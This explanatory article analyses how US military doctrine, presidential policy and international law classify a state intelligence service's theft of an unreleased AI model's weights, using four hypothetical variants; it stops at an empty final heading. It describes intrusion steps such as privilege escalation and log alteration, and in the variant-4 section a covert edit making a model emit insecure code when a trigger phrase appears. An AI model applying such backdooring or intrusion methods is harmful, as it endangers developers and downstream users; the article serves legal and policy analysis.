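# Computer network exploitation, computer network attack and the theft of AI model weights

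## What exploitation, attack and model weights are

Computer network exploitation (CNE) means entering computers or networks without permission to gather information or prepare later operations. Computer network attack (CNA) means using computer networks to disrupt, deny, degrade or destroy information, computers or networks. Both terms come from the US military of the 1990s and still shape arguments about what one state may do inside another's computers. Governments have largely tolerated exploitation as a form of spying and treated attack as more serious. The theft of an AI model's weights, the learned numbers that encode its abilities, fits this distinction awkwardly because a thief can copy the weights without damaging anything, yet may take the owner's most valuable asset.

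*Overview, Findings, and Recommendations*, the first chapter of a 2009 National Academies study of cyberattack, gives an example of each. A virus that erases the hard disk of every computer it infects is an attack, while one that searches the disk and e-mails its maker every file containing a credit card number is an exploitation. The second virus leaves the disk working as well as before, and the owner may never learn that anything happened.

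### Why the military wanted two words

In January 2009 US Strategic Command, then responsible for American network warfare, drew up *The Cyber Warfare Lexicon* for its planners. The lexicon uses the shorter names "cyber attack" and "cyber exploitation". Attack covers actions "intended to deny or manipulate information" or infrastructure in cyberspace, and it is a form of "fires", the military term for the use of weapons against a target. Exploitation covers intelligence collection and the "enabling operations" that find and identify targets for later use.

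In this scheme, a planner can measure denial. USSTRATCOM wrote it as a function D(s, l, t), where s is the scope (which of the target's functions are denied), l is the level (how much of its capacity is denied) and t is the time. Degrading a target removes a percentage of its capacity, disrupting it removes all of its capacity for a while, and destroying it is the limit as the level approaches 100 per cent and the time approaches infinity. The example was a bridge, which soldiers can block with disabled vehicles, weaken until it bears only light traffic, or bring down. Manipulation is a separate kind of attack, in which an intruder uses the owner's system for the intruder's own purposes while the system may seem to run normally.

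Exploitation has a different purpose from attack, and the two purposes can conflict. A commander may want to silence an enemy's communication channel when an intelligence officer would rather keep listening to it. *A Military Perspective on Cyberattack*, by the National Academies, called this conflict "classic".

Attack and exploitation also needed different approvals. Owens, Dam and Lin, who edited the National Academies study, placed attack by Strategic Command under Title 10 of the US Code, which governs the armed forces, and exploitation by the National Security Agency (NSA) under Title 50, which covers intelligence. Strategic Command sketched three levels of permission for weapons: release by a combatant commander, release by a commander within particular approved plans, and release only by the president or secretary of defense. The National Academies reported that in the Kosovo conflict,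 some requests to use information operations such as network attack took so long to clear that the operations were no longer useful.

Intelligence collection could rely on older authority. According to the historian Matthew Jones in *The spy who pwned me*, a 1992 Pentagon definition still counted exploitation as part of "information warfare", but around 1996 officials made CNE a separate category, which placed hacking for information under the existing legal category of espionage. Jones regards this as a choice about authority, made before lawyers or doctrine writers had settled what hacking was. His reading gets some support from the fact that, from 2005, one officer both directed the NSA and commanded the military's network warfare component, and so held both kinds of authority.

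### The steps of an intrusion

Computer network exploitation and attack require nearly the same technical work, however the law classifies them. In both, an intruder needs a vulnerability, access to it, and a payload, which is the action taken once inside. The National Academies' *Technical and Operational Considerations in Cyberattack and Cyberexploitation* compares the vulnerability to an easily picked lock on a file cabinet. Access is a way to reach the cabinet, which is simple in a Washington office and hard on the International Space Station. The payload is what the intruder does with the papers inside. An attacker destroys or alters them, while an exploiter copies them.

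After breaking into a computer network, an intruder usually has to move through it to reach the target. The flaw that lets the intruder in, which USSTRATCOM called the "access vulnerability", is often different from the flaw that lets the intruder achieve the objective, which it called the "objective vulnerability". Between the two, the intruder tries to turn ordinary access into the privileged access of a system administrator.

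The National Academies' *An Intelligence Community Perspective on Cyberattack and Cyberexploitation* illustrates the whole sequence with an imaginary operation. A defence ministry keeps its secret network off the internet, but one administrator has created a weakness by connecting a modem to a work computer to dial in from home. A foreign service reroutes the administrator's calls to a fake login screen, which captures the name and password and so gives the service access. The service uses the administrator's privileges to move across the network and install a program that inspects all passing traffic. The program saves interesting messages to a file, which the service downloads at night.

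If the service wanted to do damage, it would follow the same steps up to the download. Jones quotes an internal NSA document from 2004: "If you can exploit it, you can attack it." The National Academies noted that an intruder with the access to copy a file could almost as easily rewrite it.

The same software can be used first for exploitation and then for attack. In another of the study's scenarios, an intelligence service plants hidden programs in a foreign company that is bidding for a large contract. The programs first send home the details of the bid. As the deadline approaches, they alter the company's files so that its offer compares badly. The National Academies suggested that adding this second function costs so little that a procurement manager might well order it as routine. A victim who finds the programs early may therefore be unable to tell whether they are meant for exploitation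 or attack.

Stealth matters much more in exploitation than in attack, however, because the exploiter usually wants to stay and keep collecting. The steps the two share are also more harmful than the image of someone photographing papers implies. Breaking into a computer alters it, as Jones points out, and an implant left behind gives the implant's owner control of a general-purpose machine. He compares the implant to a listening device that its distant controller could turn into a bomb at any time.

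### The Joint Chiefs' revision of 2010

By 2010 the military was dissatisfied with the two terms. General James Cartwright, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, complained in his memorandum *Joint Terminology for Cyberspace Operations* that "computer network attack" (CNA) could describe anything from corrupting a database to destroying an electrical power grid. An officer who heard "CNA" could not tell the purpose of the mission or the kind of target, as a pilot can from "defensive counter-air", and could not easily work out which legal authorities applied.

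The attached lexicon kept a definition of CNA and added the word "manipulate" to the older list of disrupting, denying, degrading and destroying. CNE had been doing the work of several terms, and the lexicon split it up by mission:

| New term | What people had been calling CNE |
|---|---|
| Advance force operations | Secretly placing access or software ahead of a specific planned operation |
| Cyber operational preparation of the environment | Non-intelligence work to find vulnerabilities and secure future access or control, ahead of possible military operations |
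| Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance | Collection in support of cyber defence or of offensive military operations in cyberspace |
| Joint intelligence preparation of the operational environment | Mapping networks and cyber capabilities for a planned operation |
| Sensitive reconnaissance | High-risk, politically delicate operations that need extra coordination between agencies |
| Special reconnaissance | Operations by special forces or other unconventional means, such as a person planting a tool by hand |

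The second row matters most for the boundary between exploitation and attack, because it places the work of securing future access outside intelligence. Under the lexicon, a "logic bomb" or "sleeper" program able to disrupt critical systems at an adversary's will could support a finding of hostile intent even while dormant.

The new definition changed one word in what remained of CNE, which now meant gathering data "about" target systems rather than "from" them, as the older joint definition had it. The drafters said they wanted to separate CNE from signals intelligence, the collection of information from intercepted communications and other electronic sources. Under the new wording, CNE covers finding out how a network is built and where it is weak, while reading the secrets stored there counts as signals intelligence.

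Model weights fit this narrower definition poorly. They are data from the developer's system rather than about it, and unlike a network map or a list of software versions, they reveal little about the computers that store them. Copying weights is therefore exploitation in the common sense of the word, but under the 2010 definition it looks more like signals intelligence. The lexicon is inconsistent, though. Its entry on intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance still allows the name CNE for operations "intended purely for the collection of foreign intelligence", so anyone who cites the lexicon has to say which entry they mean. Cartwright offered it only as a starting point for revising other texts, and current joint doctrine uses the terms "cyberspace exploitation" and "cyberspace attack" instead.

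### What weights are, and what copying them takes away

A language model is a long calculation that turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and turns the result back into text. The weights are the numbers it uses to multiply and add. Training sets them through many small corrections, and afterwards they hold nearly everything the model has learned. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, calls them the "crown jewels" of an AI developer's work.

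Model weights are attractive to thieves because they cost far more to make than to use. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. Rebuilding such a model would require computing power, training data and the accumulated technical tricks. According to RAND, someone who has the weights needs only enough computing power to run the model and its architecture, the plan of how the layers fit together. RAND put the cost of running the model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), and a thief might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights.

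Weights are also compact for what they contain. Take a model with one trillion parameters and suppose that each takes up two bytes:

1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2,000,000,000,000 bytes, or 2 terabytes.

A pocket-sized drive holds that much, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection would transfer it in about four and a half hours. That is still a lot of data to move unnoticed, and RAND considers the size of frontier models an advantage for defenders because it makes copying easier to monitor or prevent. An engineer can, by contrast, memorise a model's architecture and leave the building with it.

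Unlike the theft of a prototype engine, copying model weights leaves the owner with a model that works exactly as before. The developer loses exclusive possession, so it no longer decides alone who runs the model, for what purpose and with what safeguards. The police may one day return a stolen engine, but nobody can recall copied weights. Even if the thief handed over a drive, the developer could not know whether another copy existed. The weights of leading models have already leaked at least once, and perhaps twice. RAND cites press reports of leaks from Meta in 2023 and from the French company Mistral in 2024.

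### The case of State A and State B

Exclusive possession is worth most before release, since a developer that publishes its weights has no reason left to guard any particular copy. Suppose, then, that State B's intelligence service breaks into an AI developer in State A and reaches the weights of a model that the developer has not released. State B would have uses for them. Writing about China, The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* lists military applications, the discovery of unknown software flaws, and faster AI research at home. What the service does once it reaches the weights varies:

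1. In variant 1 it copies the weights and alters the logs, the machines' records of who did what, to hide its visit.
2. In variant 2 it copies the weights and leaves dormant access in the training cluster, the linked computers on which the developer trains its models.
3. In variant 3 it copies the weights and erases the developer's own copies.
4. In variant 4 it secretly alters the model or the data on which the developer trains it.

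The developer would notice variant 3 quickly because its model would be gone. In the other three variants, the model may keep responding as usual, and engineers who find traces of a break-in may need a long investigation to tell which variant happened.

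## How to classify a weight theft under US doctrine

Under US doctrine, a service that copies an unreleased model's weights is engaged in exploitation, even if it alters the logs to hide the intrusion, but erasing the developer's copies is an attack. Dormant access and secret alteration are harder to classify because the official texts apply different tests to them. An American official who knew everything about State B's intrusion would consult military doctrine first, then presidential policy, then the Defense Department's guidance on the law of war.

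### Intent names the mission, effects name the action

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Cyberspace Operations* (Joint Publication 3-12, 2018) sets out the military doctrine, which classifies operations by mission and by action. Commanders name a mission by the "intent or objective of the issuing authority", whatever units, tools or legal powers they use. An offensive mission projects power through foreign networks, a defensive one defeats a particular threat, and a third kind runs and secures the Defense Department's own network. Commanders name each action within a mission only by the effects it creates. The same action, such as breaking into a foreign server, can therefore belong to an offensive or a defensive mission.

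Actions in foreign networks are either attack or exploitation. "Cyberspace attack" creates "noticeable denial effects" by degrading, disrupting or destroying something in cyberspace, or by manipulating information in a way that leads to denial in the physical world. "Cyberspace exploitation" is every other action in those networks, including collecting information, mapping systems, keeping access to them and placing tools there for later use.

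An official would therefore first ask whether anyone has lost the use of a system or its data. If nobody has, the official would ask whether the intruder changed information so that something physical would stop working. If the answer is again no, the action is exploitation by default. To count as an attack, an effect must be "noticeable", but the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept one that users will discover "either immediately or eventually".

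The degrees of denial are much the same as those in Strategic Command's 2009 lexicon, with the addition that planners judge destruction over the span of a conflict, because an owner with enough time and money can rebuild many targets. A developer that lost every copy of its weights, for example, could train the model again. In peacetime there is no conflict to set the period, so an official would have to choose another, perhaps the length of the developer's lead over its competitors.

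Strictly, the doctrine covers only military operations. The Joint Chiefs of Staff exclude the work that national intelligence agencies do for national priorities, and the thief in State A is an intelligence service. If an American agency stole weights to learn what a rival's model could do, "cyberspace exploitation" would correctly describe the effects of the theft, but the agency would operate under other rules.

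The Joint Chiefs also revised the 2018 text in December 2022, according to DefenseScoop's *New DOD doctrine officially outlines and defines ‘expeditionary cyberspace operations’*. The revision is unclassified but available only to holders of Defense Department access cards. DefenseScoop saw a copy and described a new definition for cyber operations that require forces to deploy physically. It mentioned no change to the definitions of attack or exploitation, but the public cannot check this, and the 2018 wording remains the latest it can cite.

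### When collection needed the president's approval

The White House's *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy* of October 2012, better known as Presidential Policy Directive 20, drew the line differently. The directive, which Edward Snowden leaked, defines "cyber collection" as an intrusion made primarily to collect intelligence, without the owner's permission and with the intent to remain undetected.

A "cyber effect", by contrast, is the manipulation, disruption, denial, degradation or destruction of computers, networks or the information on them. An intruder who rewrites a log manipulates information and so creates a cyber effect. But the White House counted steps that are "essential and inherent" to collection, such as avoiding detection or attribution, as part of the collection "even if they create cyber effects". The operation in variant 1 is therefore still collection despite the altered logs.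 However, an intelligence service that shut down the developer's whole network for a week to cover a download would struggle to argue that the shutdown was inherent in copying a file.

The label mattered because the two kinds of operation faced different rules. The US government was to obtain consent in advance from any foreign country where it expected an operation to cause effects. The White House made exceptions for approved military action, for self-defence, and for cases where the president found a strong enough need. It set no such condition for collection and left the existing procedures, which it considered effective, almost unchanged.

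The directive did add one requirement. If the head of an agency judged any cyber operation reasonably likely to have "significant consequences", the president had to approve it specifically, and this applied to collection too. The White House listed five such consequences:

- deaths
- a major response by others against the United States
- major damage to property
- serious harm to US foreign policy
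- a serious blow to the US economy

Collection needed such a rule because some of the harms on the list depend on how the victim reacts, whatever the intruder did to the machines. A government that discovers a theft may retaliate or break off negotiations even though every file is still in place, and the president would have to deal with the result. If State B had a similar rule, its intelligence service would probably need the head of government's approval to steal an unreleased frontier model from State A, since State A might well respond.

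However, the rule is a poor measure of the wrong done to State A. Three of the five consequences are harms to the country that does the spying. A foreign company's loss of exclusive possession of its weights is not on the list, and would count only if it provoked a response or harmed the spying country's economy.

President Trump revoked the directive in 2018 and replaced it with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 and later policies (Cooper and Chertoff, 2026, *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*). The memorandum is classified. *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* (Nextgov/FCW, 2025) reported that officials planned to re-examine it too.

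A public document from August 2026 nevertheless uses much of the old wording. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) sets up a programme in which vetted companies hack foreign criminal groups under federal supervision. It does not govern operations against states, so it is only indirect evidence of how officials now think about them. Its definition of a "Cyber Surveillance Operation" closely follows the old definition of collection but allows less interference. The intruder may manipulate or briefly disrupt a system only if they do not intend physical effects or harm to the usability of infrastructure, so an operation that falsified logs would still qualify.

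The 2026 memorandum also has a narrower category of operations too dangerous for ordinary approval. The category is defined by "Critical Outcomes", which are death, serious injury, and anything that amounts to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. The list no longer includes foreign policy damage or economic harm. That may reflect the choice of target, since a criminal gang cannot cut diplomatic ties or impose sanctions.

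### Intrusions made solely to acquire information

*Cyber Operations*, chapter 16 of the Defense Department's Law of War Manual, addresses spying in section 16.3.2, which covers operations that resemble traditional intelligence work, "such as unauthorized intrusions into computer networks solely to acquire information". International law would probably treat these like other spying, according to the chapter, though the legality of peacetime intelligence has to be judged case by case. The chapter also notes that the United States conducts such operations and that another state could interpret them as a hostile act.

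The two halves of that passage are compatible, because the first is a prediction about law and the second is a warning about what the victim may believe. An intrusion can count as espionage and still cause a crisis, which is also why the 2012 directive required presidential approval for some collection.

The word "solely" matters for State B. Variant 1 fits it, because the service altered the logs only to protect the copying. Variant 2 fits only if the dormant access is there for more copying. Elsewhere in the chapter, *Cyber Operations* includes securing access to key network systems and implanting malicious code among its examples of preparation for a military assault. Access left in a training cluster for later sabotage looks much more like such preparation than like espionage.

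The chapter also gives an example close to weight theft, collecting foreign intelligence to understand "technological developments", but the fit is imperfect. A spy who reads a report on a foreign engine understands the engine better but still has to build one, whereas State B's service can run the stolen model even if it understands very little about how it works.

The Department of Defense's current guidance on copying data is older than any of the language models that a state might now want to steal. The department has updated its Law of War Manual three times since publishing it in June 2015, most recently in July 2023. The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* found that none of the 2023 changes affected the substance of the cyber chapter. It dates the chapter's last update to December 2016 and criticizes the chapter for still citing the 2013 edition of Joint Publication 3-12.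 Lawfare's *Cyber Operations and the New Defense Department Law of War Manual* noted that the chapter is 15 pages long and relies considerably on a 1999 paper by the department's general counsel. The manual cites that paper when it compares network intrusion with traditional espionage.

### Title 10 and Title 50

Owens and colleagues placed attack under Title 10 and exploitation under Title 50. This is a fair first approximation, but current doctrine also places some exploitation under Title 10. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe Title 50 as covering both military and foreign intelligence operations, and they treat military exploitation as part of an offensive or defensive mission that a military order authorises. An army unit might copy a file under Title 10 to prepare a strike, and the NSA might copy the same file under Title 50 for its analysts.

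The distinction determines who may approve an operation. *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* (Wiley Rein, 2026) explains that the 2018 memorandum delegated the defense secretary's Title 10 authorities so that US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, could carry out offensive operations more quickly. These US rules do not bind State B, and State A's server logs would not show which branch of State B's government had approved the operation.

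### The four variants

With the facts known, the three tests give these results:

| What State B's service does | Joint Publication 3-12 | Presidential Policy Directive 20 | Law of War Manual, section 16.3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Copies the weights and alters logs | Exploitation | Cyber collection | Resembles traditional intelligence |
| 2. Copies the weights and leaves dormant access | Exploitation | Collection if the access is for more copying; an offensive effects operation if it is for disruption | Resembles traditional intelligence only if the access is for more copying |
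| 3. Copies the weights and erases the developer's copies | Exploitation, then attack | Offensive effects operation | Does not fit, because the service did more than acquire information |
| 4. Secretly alters the model or its training data | Attack if the model loses function or something physical fails; otherwise exploitation | Offensive effects operation | Does not fit, because the service did more than acquire information |

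Variant 3 is the easiest to classify. It is an attack because the developer has lost the use of its model, and the service did not need to erase anything to copy it. If engineers restored the weights from backups the next morning, it would still be an attack, but it would count as disruption instead of destruction.

The texts classify Variant 2 differently because they treat purpose differently. In 2012 the White House defined offensive operations as those "intended to enable or produce" cyber effects, which includes access left for later sabotage. The Joint Chiefs call the same access exploitation, since nothing has stopped working. The 2026 memorandum is closer to the Joint Chiefs, because its "Cyber Effects Operation" must be one that "results in" an effect, and dormant access has not yet done so.

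The disagreement over variant 4 is sharper. Suppose State B's service edits the weights so that the model writes insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears in the request. The model does as well as before on every ordinary test, nobody loses any function, and no machine breaks. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's definitions, the edit is not yet an attack. Exploitation is the residual category, so the edit counts as exploitation. That classification might change months later if a factory ran the insecure code and State B used the flaw to halt production.

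Under the 2012 directive, the service caused a cyber effect when it manipulated the weights, before anything happened at the factory, because the weights are information on a computer. The exception for collection does not apply, because the service did not have to change the weights to collect anything.

Suppose the service corrupts the training data, and the finished model is worse than it would have been. That is degradation, and both texts should count it as an offensive act. But the developer has no uncorrupted model to compare it with, so its engineers may see only a disappointing training run. It is unclear whether an effect that looks like bad luck is "noticeable" in the Joint Chiefs' sense.

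The directive is the better guide to variant 4. Strategic Command's 2009 lexicon and the Joint Chiefs' 2010 lexicon both counted manipulation as a form of attack without requiring physical consequences. The 2018 requirement leaves out much of what could go wrong with a model that exists only as software. But the directive is also difficult to apply if the altered model only sends the developer's later research back to State B, because a lawyer could argue that the alteration was "essential and inherent" to collection.

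### What a defender can and cannot tell

Each of these classifications requires the official to know what State B intended. A defender who has just found an intruder usually does not know this, and can remain unsure for years. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group, began breaking into infrastructure organisations on Guam and the US mainland in mid-2021. In May 2023 Microsoft concluded, with only medium confidence, that the group meant to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) describes an espionage campaign that analysts assessed as pre-positioning for a conflict over Taiwan, and lists data theft among its incident types.

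Volt Typhoon's campaign continues. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the group has infiltrated hundreds of critical infrastructure networks through a rapidly changing series of hijacked devices. *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the group built this network after the crackdown, and describes a three-year operation that also had government and defence targets. Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, linked the group to "the defining threat of our generation". Hidden access of this kind is exploitation under Joint Publication 3-12.

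American agencies became more confident about the group's purpose partly because of its targets. In February 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partners judged that the choice of victims did not fit ordinary spying. A water utility has few secrets that a foreign intelligence service would want, so an intruder who stays in its network for years probably has another purpose.

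That reasoning fails for an AI developer. A training cluster holds some of the most valuable files a spy could copy, and a saboteur could do great damage there. If State A's engineers find dormant access in the cluster, State B may have left it to copy the next model, ruin the next training run, or keep both options open, and the choice of target does not help State A tell which.

One influential proposal for deterring states from seeking dominance through AI would make the problem worse. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, describes a strategy called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state made a bid for dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, and the expectation of sabotage would discourage the bid. Rivals would begin with espionage to find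 out what the state was building. They could then secretly tamper with weights or training data, move on to open cyberattacks, and as a last resort bomb data centres.

The first two steps closely resemble variants 1 and 4. Covert sabotage also takes preparation, so a state that wanted its threat to be believed would have good reason to keep access to its rivals' clusters in peacetime, as in variant 2. This matters even if no government adopts the proposal. If State A's officials have read it and cannot rule out that State B's have too, they would have to treat each intruder in a training cluster as a possible saboteur, including one who came only to copy the weights.

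### Rules written for American operators

The other weakness of these documents is that they were written to tell American officials what they could do and whose permission they needed. Naming missions by intent works for an American commander, who knows the purpose of an American operation, but State A's investigators have to guess at State B's intent. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that their planning terms "may not accurately describe" what adversaries do, because the adversary's objectives and intent may be uncertain.

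The 2012 directive is even more one-sided. It limited "cyber collection" to operations by or on behalf of the US government. Anyone else's intrusion, unless authorized under US law, was "malicious cyber activity", a term that covered attempts to compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems and information. Copying breaches confidentiality, altering breaches integrity, and erasing breaches availability, so all four variants would have been malicious cyber activity if the victim had been American. An American service that did what State B's did in variant 1 would have been engaged in cyber collection. The directive therefore doesn't support an official in State A who cites it to show that the theft was mere collection.

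The Joint Chiefs of Staff likewise use one broad term, "malicious cyberspace activity", for foreign operations. When a case needs more detail, they recommend ordinary words such as exploitation, attack or sabotage, chosen according to the specific effects. Under that approach, variant 1 is exploitation, variant 3 is an attack, and variant 4 is sabotage, which describes it more naturally than either formal category does. Variant 2 remains unresolved because the dormant access has had no effect on which to base the choice.

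## How to test a weight theft against international law

International law has no general ban on spying, so whether State B acted unlawfully depends on how its intelligence service reached the weights and what else it did in the network. Copying alone (variant 1) is unlawful only if unauthorised entry into a foreign network violates the sovereignty of the state where the network is located, and states disagree about whether it does. It is easier to argue that erasing the weights (variant 3) is unlawful. None of the variants, as described, would entitle State A to respond with force.

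### The Tallinn Manual and Rule 32

The most influential text on the subject is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* of 2017, a book of 154 rules with commentary. Michael Schmitt of the US Naval War College and the Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), a NATO-accredited research centre in Tallinn, brought together the international lawyers who wrote it. More than fifty states discussed the drafts with them, but the book gives only the experts' opinion of what the law was in 2016 and binds nobody. Jensen, one of the experts, explains in the article *The Tallinn Manual 2.0* that every rule needed unanimous agreement. The disagreements are therefore in the commentary, where "a few of the Experts" normally means one or two people.

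Under Rule 32 of the Tallinn Manual 2.0, peacetime cyber espionage by states "does not per se violate international law", but the method used may. The rule covers any clandestine use of cyber capabilities to gather information, which includes copying weights. The manual makes no legal distinction between stealing from a ministry and from a company.

One example of an unlawful method is sending an agent into another state to plug a USB drive into a computer there. Most of the experts thought this violated the host state's sovereignty, but most saw no violation in copying the same data from abroad. On the majority's view, the violation is that State B's agent acts on State A's soil. State B would therefore break the law by sending an officer into the developer's office with a drive, but not by downloading the same file from abroad, although the developer loses as much either way. According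 to the CCDCOE's *Economic cyber espionage*, an employee who carries out the weights counts as State B's agent only if State B instructs, directs or controls that person.

The experts disagreed over whether remote espionage could be severe enough to be unlawful. The Cipher Brief's *A Reference for Cyber Operations* quotes them as saying they were "incapable of achieving consensus" on the point. But Jensen reports that the majority thought exfiltration broke no rule, and that only "a few" believed it might at some point become severe enough to be illegal.

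Nuclear launch codes are a fair test of the minority view because few secrets are graver. Weights are worse to lose in that the developer cannot change the copy State B holds, whereas a government that learns of the theft can change its codes. State B can also run the model on its own computers, while launch codes are useless without the owner's missiles. But stolen codes would immediately endanger State A's control of its own arsenal, while stolen weights harm State A only through what State B later does with them, which may be something harmless, such as writing software. The minority view might well cover a model that could find unknown flaws in the software of State A's power grid, but it would be a poor fit for a model slightly better than those already on sale. In either case, an opinion held by one or two experts is weak support for accusing another government.

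### From sovereignty to armed attack

An intelligence service is an organ of its state, so international law attributes the service's acts to State B even if the service exceeded its orders. State A's lawyers then have to ask which obligation State B breached, starting with sovereignty, which has the lowest threshold.

On the strict view of sovereignty, a state breaches another state's sovereignty simply by entering computers on its territory without permission. On the effects view, which most of the Tallinn experts took, a remote operation is a breach only if it also causes physical damage or injury, stops something from functioning, or interferes with an inherently governmental function such as defence or diplomacy.

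Schmitt's Just Security article *Russia's SolarWinds Operation and International Law* applied the effects view to a 2020 campaign in which Russian intelligence hid malware in updates to a network management program. About 17,000 customers probably installed the updates, and the Russians planted back doors in some 40 companies, agencies and think tanks. Schmitt found no clear breach, because nothing had broken and reading a department's files does not make its work harder. The best argument for a breach was that the victims could trust their systems again only after replacing equipment, but Schmitt thought it "quite a stretch" to count a cost that arises only because the victim discovers the spying.

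Variants 1 and 2 are much like that campaign, and on the effects view neither is a breach. Variant 3 is probably a breach if no copy of the weights survives, since Schmitt counts a relatively permanent loss of functionality as damage. A lawyer for State B could still object that the servers work and only data has gone. If the developer has backups, the answer is less certain, because Schmitt considers it unsettled whether forcing an owner to reload essential data is enough. He says the same of making infrastructure "operate improperly", which is the closest description of variant 4.

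The next threshold is prohibited intervention, which the International Court of Justice defined by two elements in its 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment. The act must bear on a matter that the victim state may decide freely, such as its economic system or foreign policy, and it must be coercive. In the 2023 *DOD General Counsel Remarks at U.S. Cyber Command Legal Conference*, the Department of Defense's general counsel called coercion "undertheorized" but thought the test was clearest where a state has in fact been forced into or out of a course of action. Copying State A's weights does not force it to do anything. But if State B erased the weights and offered to return a copy once State A lifted its export controls on chips, that would be coercion over a policy State A is free to choose.

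A use of force depends on an operation's scale and effects. The Tallinn experts offered eight factors, most of which also appear in the Congressional Research Service's *Use of Force in Cyberspace* (2024), as a way to predict how states would react. They are not formal criteria. Applied to variant 1, they come out as follows:

- Severity counts most. Nobody is hurt and nothing is broken, though the loss may touch a critical national interest.
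- Immediacy is low, because State B needs time to put the model to use.
- Directness is low too, since any harm to State A depends on State B's later choices.
- Invasiveness is high, but espionage does not become force because the spy got deep into a well-guarded network.
- Measurability is mixed. Engineers can count the copied files but can hardly put a figure on the loss of exclusive possession.
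- Military character is weak when an intelligence service robs a company, and stronger if the model is for the armed forces.
- State involvement is complete.
- Presumptive legality favours State B. International law permits what it does not forbid, and espionage is a standard example of conduct that no rule on force forbids.

The last factor depends partly on the dispute over sovereignty. If unauthorised entry is unlawful, the presumption helps State B much less. The theft would still be unlikely to count as a use of force, because its severity is low and the chain of causes is long.

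Variant 3 does better on immediacy, directness and measurability. Under the American position of 2012, an operation is likely to be force if it proximately causes death, injury or significant destruction, but erased files do not clearly count as destruction. According to the CCDCOE's *Use of force*, France and the Netherlands accept that an operation without physical effects could qualify, and Just Security notes that France would include some severe operations against its economy. Erasing a model on which half of State A's businesses relied might qualify on that basis, but this model is unreleased, so nobody outside the developer depends on it yet.

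An armed attack, the highest threshold, is one of the "most grave" forms of force in the International Court's words. The four variants compare as follows:

| Variant | Sovereignty, strict view | Sovereignty, effects view | Prohibited intervention | Use of force | Armed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Copies weights, alters logs | Breach | No breach, for most experts | No | No | No |
| 2. Copies weights, leaves dormant access | Breach | No breach until State B uses the access to cause harm | Only if State B uses the access to coerce State A | Only if later sabotage is grave enough | Only after sabotage of the gravest kind |
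| 3. Copies weights, erases the originals | Breach | Probable breach if no copy survives; unsettled if backups do | Only if State B means to coerce State A | Unlikely | No |
| 4. Secretly alters the model or its data | Breach if State B broke in to do it | Unsettled until the model causes damage or stops working | Only if State B uses the change to coerce State A | Only if the model causes injury or serious destruction | Only if that harm is of the gravest kind |

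### What states say about sovereignty

For a plain theft of weights, then, everything depends on which view of sovereignty is the law.

The African Union has stated the strict view most clearly. In January 2024 its Peace and Security Council declared "any unauthorized access by a State" to computer infrastructure on foreign territory unlawful, and expressly rejected any minimum threshold of harm. The Council argued that such a threshold would in practice favour the most powerful states, because they have the means to operate below it. The CCDCOE's *Common position of the African Union (2024)* (2024) reproduces the text.

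France comes close to this position but is more cautious than its reputation suggests. Its armed forces ministry wrote in 2019 that unauthorised penetration of French systems "may constitute, at the least, a breach of sovereignty" (quoted in the CCDCOE's *Cyber espionage against government departments*). The word "may" lets France decide case by case. Austria told the United Nations in 2020 that a violation of sovereignty is an internationally wrongful act. Its 2024 position paper extends this rule to industrial cyber espionage, according to *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026).

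Canada, Germany and the Netherlands have expressly endorsed the Tallinn test, and the Czech Republic, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland follow it to some extent. The United Kingdom has held since a 2018 speech by its attorney general that sovereignty is a principle behind other rules, such as the ban on intervention, but not yet a separate rule that a state can break. It entered a reservation when NATO's 2020 doctrine described sovereignty as a rule.

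The United States has taken a more flexible position. It told the United Nations in 2021 that remote operations on another state's territory are not automatically unlawful but could be "in certain circumstances", which it did not list. A year earlier, the Pentagon's general counsel had been more definite. He found no settled rule of customary law against such operations and said the department's view "shares similarities" with the British one, in remarks reproduced in the CCDCOE's *Peacetime cyber espionage*.

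Terry (2024), in *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law*, bases the legal case for the strict view on the general rule that a state may not exercise its power on another's territory. Breaking that rule has never required damage. An aircraft that crosses a border without permission breaches sovereignty even if it harms nothing, and in 2023 American officials called a Chinese balloon over the United States a "clear violation" on that basis. Anyone who wants an exception for cyber espionage must therefore show that states have created one, and Terry finds far too much opposition to conclude that they have.

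Jensen disputes the premise that sovereignty is a general rule that applies in every domain. A satellite can photograph the same military base as the balloon without violating sovereignty, because states settled on different rules for space and for air. Nor have states treated espionage on land as a violation of sovereignty in itself, though nearly all of them punish it as a crime. If sovereignty means something different in each domain, there is no general rule for cyber espionage to be an exception to, and supporters of the strict view need separate evidence from what states do and say. The satellite example seems relevant because it shows that states do not always treat harmless observation from outside as they treat an overflight. But it does not fully answer Terry, because a satellite stays outside the territory it photographs and an intruder in a server does not.

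### Kurosaki's argument about the legal gap

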